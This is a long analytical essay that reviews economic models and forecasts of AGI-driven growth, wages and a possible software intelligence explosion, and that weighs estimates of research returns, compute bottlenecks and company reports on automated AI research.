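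Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. One of their main arguments is that any number of people can use an idea at once, so doubling an economy's workers and machines, and the ideas they produce, should more than double output. For much of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth gradually sped up. This stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restart the process, because a company can spend its extra output on more AI workers straight away. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They called explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence unwarranted. The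 argument depends on AI substituting broadly for human labour, so it doesn't carry over to machines that do only most tasks.

Going from automating most work to automating all of it may matter even more for wages. In the ten-task example, the nine automated tasks are free, so all the income goes to whoever does the tenth. If all ten workers can move to that task, they share 100 units of output instead of 1, and wages rise a hundredfold. If nobody can move, the one person already doing it gets all the income and the other nine get nothing. Once machines can do the tenth task too, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs.

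Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this change in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and let machines do steadily more complex ones. If complexity has no upper limit and enough of the work is difficult, people always have something left to do and their wages may keep rising indefinitely. If there is a limit, machines reach it and wages collapse. Wages can fall before then if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers move into the remaining tasks before there is enough capital to make use of them. The outcome therefore depends on how tasks are distributed by complexity, and we can learn little about the most complex tasks from data on what machines can do today.

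Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) starts where Korinek and Suh's second scenario ends, assuming that computing power can do all economically valuable work and that its supply keeps growing. In this model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, the work that growth depends on, but people may keep some other work, perhaps live theatre. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

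A low labor share of income doesn't have to mean low wages. If the computing power needed to replace an accountant could earn $200,000 a year doing something else, the accountant can still charge up to $200,000. If it could earn only $2,000, the accountant can charge no more than that. Restrepo's result depends on computing power becoming abundant, which is a stronger assumption than AI being able to do the job.

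### Will people keep buying what gets cheap?

A task that gets cheaper adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of spending. If machines improve by 50 per cent a year at work that makes up 40 per cent of spending, they add about 20 percentage points to growth. Once that work is so cheap that it makes up only 2 per cent of spending, the same improvement adds about one point.

William Nordhaus used this logic to test whether a singularity was approaching in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. He pointed out that rapid progress in computing can come to drive overall growth only if information substitutes well for everything else. In that case, economists should already see signs such as accelerating productivity, a rising share of income going to capital, and rising spending on information as its price falls. He concluded that the singularity was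 not near. His data predate ChatGPT, so his tests are more useful today than his conclusion.

Quiggin (2026) asks the same question of the current boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He uses the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly the amount people buy responds to its price. If the price falls to a hundredth of what it was and the elasticity is e, spending changes by a factor of 100^(e−1). With an elasticity of 1.2, people spend 2.5 times as much as before and computing makes up more of the economy, while with an elasticity of 0.8 they spend 40 per cent as much. Quiggin observes that the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant.

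Quiggin sees two possible outcomes. AI could grow until it takes over the economy, or it could transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others largely unaffected. In the second case, the companies building data centres would lose most of their money. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present but says nobody can tell. In a 2005 essay reprinted with this argument, he remarks that he could download shelves of books in minutes but had waited six weeks for a printed one to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship.

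The long record near 1 is good evidence about computers that couldn't do most jobs, but weaker evidence about AGI, because employers could spend money on machines that can do any job instead of on wages. Demand for computation should then respond much more strongly to price than demand for spreadsheets and video did. Nordhaus's and Quiggin's tests would probably show this only once machines had begun to replace labour on a large scale.

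### Taking AGI literally

Some economists accept that AGI may arrive but still expect moderate growth. Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, thinks they haven't taken their own assumption seriously. In his 2026 draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, he defines AGI as the ability to do every task that any human can do, including obscure skills and, through robots, physical work. He treats each AGI as one more worker in a standard model.

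He starts with 100 million AGIs, roughly the number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 that he expects to exist in 2030, and assumes that their number doubles every year. In the standard model, labour has an exponent of two-thirds, so that with capital K and labour L

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

Doubling labour each year would raise output by 59 per cent a year under the formula (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59), not by a third as Cunningham says. But the workforce doesn't double at first, because the 100 million AGIs join about 170 million American workers. The total grows from 270 to 370 million in the first year and to 570 million in the second, which raises output by about 23 and then 33 per cent. Capital would grow too, as people invested part of the extra output. Cunningham expects output to be roughly doubling every year before long. Eventually land, energy and minerals would slow growth.

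He considers the objection that businesses take decades to adopt new technology. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a half-life of 20 years. If potential output doubles annually, actual output still grows by 3.5 per cent in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 56 per cent in the fifth, because the gap keeps widening. By the end of the fifth year, actual output is almost three times its starting level. The argument depends on whether firms and builders really could close 3.5 per cent of the gap when potential output is 32 times what it was. In that fifth year they would have to add slightly more than the entire starting economy, and roughly twice that amount the year after.

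Cunningham doesn't consider bottlenecks an objection, because if people still have to do some task, AGI hasn't arrived. This is correct by his definition, and it means that much of the argument over bottlenecks is about when AGI will arrive. He adds that claims about the limits of intelligence are also irrelevant, since he assumes only that there are more workers, not that any of them is cleverer than a person.

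Even if machines can do every task, there may not be enough of them to do all the work. Cunningham counts chips, but physical work also needs robots. An economy with 100 million artificial minds and one million robots could expand mental work far more than physical work such as plumbing. Physical work would remain a bottleneck until factories had built enough robots. If Cunningham has only overestimated how many workers a chip is equivalent to, a tenfold error would mean a delay of just log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years with annual doubling. A shortage of robots, mines or power stations could take much longer to fix.

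Some customers also want a human being. Imas calls this the relational sector, made up of goods and services whose value comes partly from a person's involvement. Patel's interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, *What remains scarce after AGI?*, includes ballet as an example. If people spent nearly all their extra income on live ballet by human dancers, growth would be slow even after machines could dance perfectly. Cunningham answers that such tastes affect who earns the income but don't stop the output of everything else from doubling. He also thinks history gives little reason to expect these tastes to prevail, because most people have swapped local tailors and musicians for factory clothes and recordings. He seems right about physical output, but measured growth could still slow if spending shifted heavily towards human services, for the same reason that it slows when any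 cheap good loses its share of spending.

### When organisations of machines beat organisations of people

Imas, Koh and Legg place the turning point elsewhere in their essay *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026) and the longer paper behind it. They object to comparing one machine with one person, because most production takes place in organisations. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI more than twenty years ago, has coauthored a theory in which reaching the level of an average person changes surprisingly little.

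Their example uses the harmonic mean again. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Working alone, each has a combined competence of

2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8.

A firm with equal numbers of both kinds of worker averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 4 at both skills easily beats every individual, but a thousand copies of it still average 4 at each, so the human firm does better if coordination and costs are equal. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of complementary people "mosaic intelligence". According to Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026), they also tested 100 people in six fields and found that complementary pairs did 32 per cent better than random pairs. This supports the idea that mixing skills helps people, but it doesn't show that such pairs would beat a current AI.

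Competence determines how much each worker produces. A separate quantity, coordination, determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and divided loyalties outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work. If c is the workers' average coordination, the firm's best size in the example is

1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1.

Ordinary workers have a c of 0.75, which makes the best firm size six people. The best size rises to about 16 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size because each extra worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative". Such AI could form giant firms that suddenly push human firms out of the market. Improving AI's competence alone mostly changes what people do inside firms and may make firms smaller.

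Imas and colleagues cite evidence that today's AI systems are well below the threshold. In one set of tests, teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and in another, adding agents cut performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Both studies date from 2025, so current models may do better. Imas and colleagues expect copies of one model to have natural advantages at coordination, because they can pass on their complete working notes and have no careers to protect. They say whether and when AI will cross the threshold is an open empirical question.

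The change is sudden partly because of the formula, which they admit is somewhat ad hoc. They assume that a firm coordinates equally well at any size, so a score just above 1 allows unlimited expansion. Real AI agents might coordinate well in groups of a thousand and badly in groups of a million, which would produce large firms but no sharp transition. The model compares one market arrangement with another and doesn't produce a growth rate, so it can't show whether the economy would grow by 5 per cent a year or 50.

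The argument by Imas and colleagues conflicts with Cunningham's less than it appears to, because their "minimal AGI" matches the average person, while Cunningham's AGI can do whatever any person can do. In the example, Cunningham's AGI would score 9 at both coding and writing, and would match the best human managers' 0.97 for coordination. Under the output formula, its best firm would have about 57 agents producing 44 units each, compared with 13 for each member of the best human firm. It would have this large advantage without crossing the coordination threshold. The claim that AGI changes little is therefore true only of a fairly weak AGI.

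Even minimal AGI affects pay. Companies can rent any number of copies for the price of the computing power, so a skill that machines match is no longer scarce. According to Infobae's report on the essay, the wage for that skill then becomes tied to the price of computing power. Imas expects AI's impact to show up in wages before employment or market structure. If he is right, steady employment is poor evidence that AI is having no effect.

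### What economists and technologists forecast

Official forecasts for the United States barely mention any of this. *AI's phony war?*, a newsletter article, reports that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both expect growth of less than 2 per cent a year over the next decade. Moll and Imas collect much higher forecasts from people close to the AI companies. A survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), falls between the two. It polled economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public.

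| Forecaster | Annual growth | Years for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, Federal Reserve | Under 2% | More than 35 |
| Goldman Sachs | Just over 2% | Just under 35 |
| Median in each group surveyed | 2.5% | 28 |
| Survey, if AI progress is rapid | About 4% | 18 |
| Moll and Imas's "reasonable baseline" | 4–5% | 14–18 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | 5–7 |
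| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | 30% or more | Under 3 |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 100%, in the 2030s | 1 |

Moll and Imas recommend thinking first about how rich people will be, and then about the growth rate this implies. Growth of only 4.7 per cent a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, which may seem a bold forecast. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

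The lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from a formula that multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on them. If AI cuts costs by 15 per cent on 5 per cent of tasks, productivity rises by 0.75 per cent. *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (梁, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu used this method to estimate that AI would add no more than 0.66 per cent to productivity over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* notes that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different inputs into the same formula and got a very different result. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it can't show what would happen if machines did nearly everything. Acemoglu's figure is for AI that takes over few tasks, so it isn't a forecast for AGI.

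In a 2026 paper, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti allow for much more automation, including of research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that in their model, weak links, another name for bottleneck tasks, leave output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Under other assumptions, the same model produces growth above 20 per cent that keeps accelerating.

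### Do they disagree about ability or about its effects?

People have tried to settle this by argument. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 per cent and the median AI expert 25 per cent. Participants read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers, which gave them a reason to understand the other side. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 per cent and the experts' was unchanged, so the experts' estimate was now ten times the superforecasters' rather than five.

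The institute then tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Their forecasts still didn't converge, even after they spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the opposing case to its supporters' satisfaction.

The article's explanation is that both sides' arguments are weak evidence, so people reasonably keep most of their starting beliefs. A model like Jones and Tonetti's, which yields either an explosion or business as usual depending on the inputs, gives people little reason to change their minds. If an argument is twice as likely to look convincing when explosive growth is coming as when it isn't, then by Bayes' rule someone who gives explosive growth a 5 per cent chance should move to 9.5 per cent, and someone who gives it 25 per cent should move to 40. Both have learned from the argument, but they are further apart in percentage points. Moving the first person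 to 25 per cent would take an argument more than six times as likely to look convincing when explosive growth is coming as when it isn't.

This explains why the disagreement persists, but the 2026 survey gives better evidence of what it is about. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, reports that the 69 economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They therefore disagree about ability with anyone at an AI company who expects that scenario. But they forecast growth of only about 4 per cent in the rapid scenario, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. Persuading them that rapid progress was certain would close about 1.5 percentage points of a gap that is at least 7.5 points wide if Amodei is right, so most of the gap comes from disagreement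 about how AI would affect growth.

Cunningham finds the 4 per cent baffling, because he reads the rapid scenario as close to his own definition of AGI. The scenario says "most" tasks, so bottlenecks in the rest could explain the forecast, but only to a limited extent. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year for 25 years makes the economy about 45 per cent larger. In the model with an elasticity of one half and workers who can move, making just 17 per cent of tasks free has the same effect (1 ÷ 0.83² ≈ 1.45). Economists who forecast 4 per cent must expect something besides bottleneck tasks to hold growth back, such as slow adoption, a lack of physical capital or very strong complementarity, or else they haven't thought through the scenario.

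Moll and Imas spell out what they have in mind. They are "extremely bullish on AI" and believe that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, so they largely agree with the technologists about ability. They think double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would also require:

- fast automation across the whole economy
- continued high spending on whatever machines automate
- buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it
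- no AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value
- explosive technological progress because AI automates research.

All five would have to hold for explosive growth, but they aren't independent. AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, so multiplying five separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu hold the opposite combination of views. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Patel's interview with them, they expect explosive growth but not before about 2045, and they reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. Besiroglu compares that idea to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, transport, law and finance also mattered. So someone can doubt that machines will soon be able to do everything and still expect enormous effects when they can.

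The two camps are also less uniform than they appear in public debate. The median AI company employee in the survey expected growth of 2.5 per cent, the same as the median economist. Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas may be better informed than the typical employee, but people hear about them partly because their forecasts are striking.

Some disagreements about AI's economic effects are really about what machines will be able to do. When economists say that messy jobs will slow growth, they are predicting that machines won't be able to do those jobs, at least not cheaply. Disagreements about customers who want human service, copper shortages or how fast firms can build factories would remain even if everyone agreed on what machines could do. Moll has bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. He would win even if growth peaked at 12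 per cent, far above the 4 to 5 per cent that he and Imas consider reasonable.

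## Would human-level AI researchers soon produce something far above human level?

Machines might need to do only AI research to speed up AI progress, but they would have to do nearly every kind of work to remove the limits on economic growth. I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. If he was right, AI would remain at human level only briefly. An explosion would depend on whether the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

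The fastest version of this feedback loop involves only software, meaning the algorithms, training methods, data and code that determine how much a company gets out of its chips. Better chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion in their 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

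### When does the loop speed up?

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips, and let R be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

S = Rʳ,

where r measures how well research pays off. To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Once AI does all the research, S also sets the size of the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers if each one needs half as much computing. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes

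2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement (first doubling = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 |

If the first doubling takes four months, a thousandfold improvement takes about a year and a half when r is 1.5 and almost 18 years when r is 0.7. With r at 1.5 the doubling times also add up to a finite total,

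1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + … ≈ 4.8,

so on paper there is no limit to the number of doublings within about 19 months. In reality some physical limit would stop them. Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the extreme case where ideas never get harder to find. At r = 1.5 they do get harder, and each doubling takes 59 per cent more effort than the one before.

A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a large burst of progress. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every eight months, and automation suddenly makes the research workforce ten times as productive. The next doubling takes 24 days. With r at 0.7, each one after that takes longer, but the first eight still fit into less than two years, compared with more than five at the old pace. By then progress has slowed to its old speed, and software is about 250 times as efficient. *Unbundling the intelligence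 explosion*, a blog post, reports a similar result from someone else's model, with 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, assuming r is 0.7 and there are no new chips. So human-level AI researchers could produce something well above human level even if the acceleration eventually faded.

### How large is r?

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort and found that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1.

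Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. The September paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't independent support for their report.

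These estimates are shaky. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect figures for both halves of the ratio. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and estimates of efficiency growth run from about threefold to tenfold. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, then

r = ln 3 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.6.

If efficiency and effort both triple, r is 1, and if efficiency grows tenfold while effort triples, r is 2.1. Counting only researchers as effort tends to make r too high, because computing power for experiments has grown faster than staff and accounts for some of the efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues include computing power and estimate r at about 1, the border between progress speeding up and slowing down.

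Much of the older data comes from a 2024 survey that Ho wrote with Erdil and Besiroglu, the two economists who reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. The survey covers narrow fields such as computer vision and programs that solve logic problems, and one of its datasets spans only four years. Nobody knows whether the same r would apply to making AI better at research in general, or whether it would stay constant through a thousandfold improvement.

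Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else gets in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The timing depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing at the start. In the simple model with r = 1.5, progress gets ten times faster once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, which takes about 2.5 years if efficiency is initially tripling each year and 1.2 years if it is growing tenfold. A thousandfold rise is also more than the field has achieved since 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 in that time.

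### Not enough chips for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, which the simple model leaves out by treating research as pure thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of released models, and the rest to experiments. Chan and colleagues think the chips of one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. But the AIs would have to share those chips with their experiments. If they couldn't run any more experiments than a few thousand people do now, they could improve on those people's work only by choosing better experiments.

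Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from small tests, the same chips can run many more of them. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

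There is some evidence that small tests can mislead. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the initial stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some new ideas therefore pay off only with enough computing power behind them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

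where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Improving it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing at all until the company buys more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that need large computers because they knew large computers were coming. With a fixed number of chips they would have had a reason to look for other kinds.

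The supply of chips also grows, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This second loop is already running inside AI companies. It is slower because it requires building data centres, which local opposition can block. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Harder ideas and wasted effort

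In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. Critics often cite this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but r already accounts for it. The objection holds only if ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows. In human research, they usually do, because the number of scientists increases slowly. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

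A better form of the objection is that the AI workforce may waste more of its effort than people do. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the newsletter Interconnects, predicts more loss and repetition as companies put more agents on a problem, and progress that looks closer to a straight line than an exponential. Past estimates of r already include the duplicated work in growing teams of people. But copies of one model may have the same ideas at the same time. If doubling the number of copies raised useful effort by only 41 per cent, then even with r at 1.5 each doubling of efficiency would take

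1.59 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 1.12

times as long as the last, and progress would slow down.

AI may also be good at finding one kind of improvement and soon use it up. If the code that runs on the chips is 50 per cent efficient, for example, its speed can at most double. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore model not only r but also the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns to working in parallel. That distance and those diminishing returns are both hard to measure in advance.

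### The slow parts of research

AI research can have bottlenecks, just as the economy can. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to just over $50 million, so overall efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too.

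The remaining process could require good judgement about which questions are worth asking, which researchers call taste. AI does best at tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making a finished model run faster. Judging a new model design is harder because it may take a large training run. Second Thoughts' essay points out that AI research mixes creative leaps with a great deal of routine work. Its author didn't know whether a superintelligence would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at this research, and expected a messy transition lasting years. The essay predates most of the evidence on automated research, but nobody has measured the difference in productivity since.

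Davidson and three economists have shown that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues admit that there are no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would delay the rest.

Training takes time as well, currently three months or more for the largest models. In the example where the first doubling takes four months and r is 1.5, the third takes only two and a half months, so a company would have a better method for its next model before it finished training the current one. Companies can partly avoid the problem by improving an existing model instead of starting again. They can also use efficiency gains to shorten training, but then less of each gain goes into making the model more capable. Eth and Davidson expect this delay and the shortage of chips to slow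 an explosion without necessarily preventing one. That seems reasonable for the early stages but less convincing as the doublings get shorter.

### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, need much better evidence than they have offered. Growth in intelligence would have to accelerate for a long time, which he considers an extraordinary assumption because growth processes normally run into obstacles. Ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up the others, and hardware has physical limits. He argues that Chalmers and Bostrom do too little to show that machine intelligence would escape these problems.

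Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, for example, the best programs' ratings rose steadily while computing power grew exponentially. If ability in general works like this, doubling software efficiency doesn't double intelligence, and the feedback loop is weaker than the word "explosion" suggests.

But progress can still be fast with steady gains per doubling if the doublings speed up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how computing power relates to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. By their estimate, each doubling adds about 4.5 points, whether it comes from more computing power or better algorithms. A thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, would add about 45 points. That is nearly three times the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the much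 stronger Claude Opus 4.8. If this took 18 months, most people would consider the change abrupt, even though each doubling had added the same number of points. The estimate assumes that the relationship holds far outside the observed range.

Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. They expect an S-shaped curve, with frictions ending the acceleration well before anything became infinite, though nobody knows when those frictions would take hold. Thorstad's argument therefore works well against a literal singularity and against the view that superintelligence simply follows from human-level AI. It is weaker against a two-year burst of growth that then fades, which would be enough to make human level a short stage. Most of his objections concern quantities that AI companies could measure, and the companies have begun to publish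 some of the figures since he wrote.

### What the companies report

The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. Chan and colleagues also report that the company's index of how much AI research its model Claude leads, meaning work Claude completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic relied partly on Claude itself to make these ratings.

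Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two results are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to take over half the work to double the speed. The calculation leaves out the help people get from AI with the other 74 per cent, but it also leaves out experiments and the time spent checking Claude's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that full self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor without human help, has not arrived and is "not inevitable".

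OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. According to GovAI's summary of the September paper, OpenAI's systems do such tasks routinely. But people still set the company's research priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that agents worked on for four to eight hours. GPT-6 Astra also fails some debugging problems that take experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. An intern is a fair comparison for a system with this record, except that a company with enough chips could run a million copies of the system, far more than the number of interns it could hire.

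OpenAI's use of its own computing power is harder to dismiss as marketing. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's July statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Still, OpenAI presumably expects something useful from the agents, since it is giving them chips that its researchers want for experiments.

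Naam, by contrast, cites the slow progress of OpenAI's models at real internal tasks as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is under way. If AI were already speeding up its own development dramatically, the effect would probably appear in the work that AI companies most want done. But his few months of data are better evidence about 2026 than about what would happen after full automation.

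Whether AI progress seems to have accelerated depends on the index used. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Anthropic's Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index. On Anthropic's own version, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and more long tasks for agents, skills he thinks matter more for starting a feedback loop.

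### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for the present, when people do much of it. In their model the loop sustains its own acceleration if

r × a × b > 1,

where a is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and b is the number of points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. They put r at 1 and b at 6.5, so a has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

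To estimate a, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, 16 ECI points earlier, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below the threshold of 15 per cent. To meet it over the whole period, Claude would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

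If a is 9 per cent, r × a × b is a little under 0.6. A 1 per cent improvement in software would eventually lead to a further 0.6 per cent, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total gain of about 2.4 per cent. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar quantity, which it calls a reproduction number. As in an epidemic, the outcome depends on whether each round is larger or smaller than the one before. Progress can be very rapid even when the number is below 1, because people and new chips can drive it, and the effect of a number above 1 may not be visible at first, because the early rounds are small.

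The figure of 9 per cent is biased in both directions. Staff probably overestimate how much Claude helps them, and making engineers faster doesn't shorten the wait for experiments, so the figure is too high in those respects. But it is also an average since early 2025, which makes it too low because each new point has probably been worth more than the last. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

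The AI Futures Project, which already expected an intelligence explosion soon, has since become more confident in that forecast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. But no published measurement yet shows the loop crossing the threshold.

### AI research is a small part of any task basket

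Thousands of people work on AI research at the leading companies. Even 10,000 would be about 0.006 per cent of the 170 million American workers. If AI took over all their work and nothing else, its score on a basket that counted each worker equally would barely change. Weighting the basket by wages wouldn't help much, because researchers earning 50 times the average would still account for a tiny share of total wages. AI could therefore start an intelligence explosion while still far from doing most economically valuable work.

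Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. It is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's and have data on how they do it. They also stand to gain a large advantage over competitors by automating it. An AI company can automate its own research without needing customers to agree, whereas a company that wants to automate nursing has to deal with hospitals, patients and regulators. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* summarises an earlier model by Davidson, in which AI also contributes to AI research somewhat before it contributes to the wider economy. In that model, it takes about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with an 80 per cent range from under one year to more than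 12.

It is less clear what such a loop would produce. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop can accelerate even if only the narrow ones improve. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid gains in mathematics, programming and other work that computers can check, and slow gains in messier work. AI could then be far above human level at designing AI but worse than a competent manager at running an office.

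*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that getting good at solving problems requires access to real ones, which come only from slow, laborious contact with the world. On this view, a million AI researchers confined to a data centre could not produce a system that was good at everything. This seems right for skills such as negotiating with a difficult supplier, where no simulation contains everything that matters. But the researchers could work on the learning method itself. If they found a way for a model to learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, the model would still need contact with the world, but much less. Cunningham and colleagues regard such a discovery as one way narrow progress could quickly become broad.

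Human-level ability at AI research is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the loop to accelerate. A system could be enough even if it were worse than people at choosing research questions, provided it did everything else quickly and cheaply. But matching the best researchers at everything might have little effect if the system cost more to run than they cost to hire, or if there were no chips left for its experiments.

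## Is AGI a milestone at all, and what could be watched instead?

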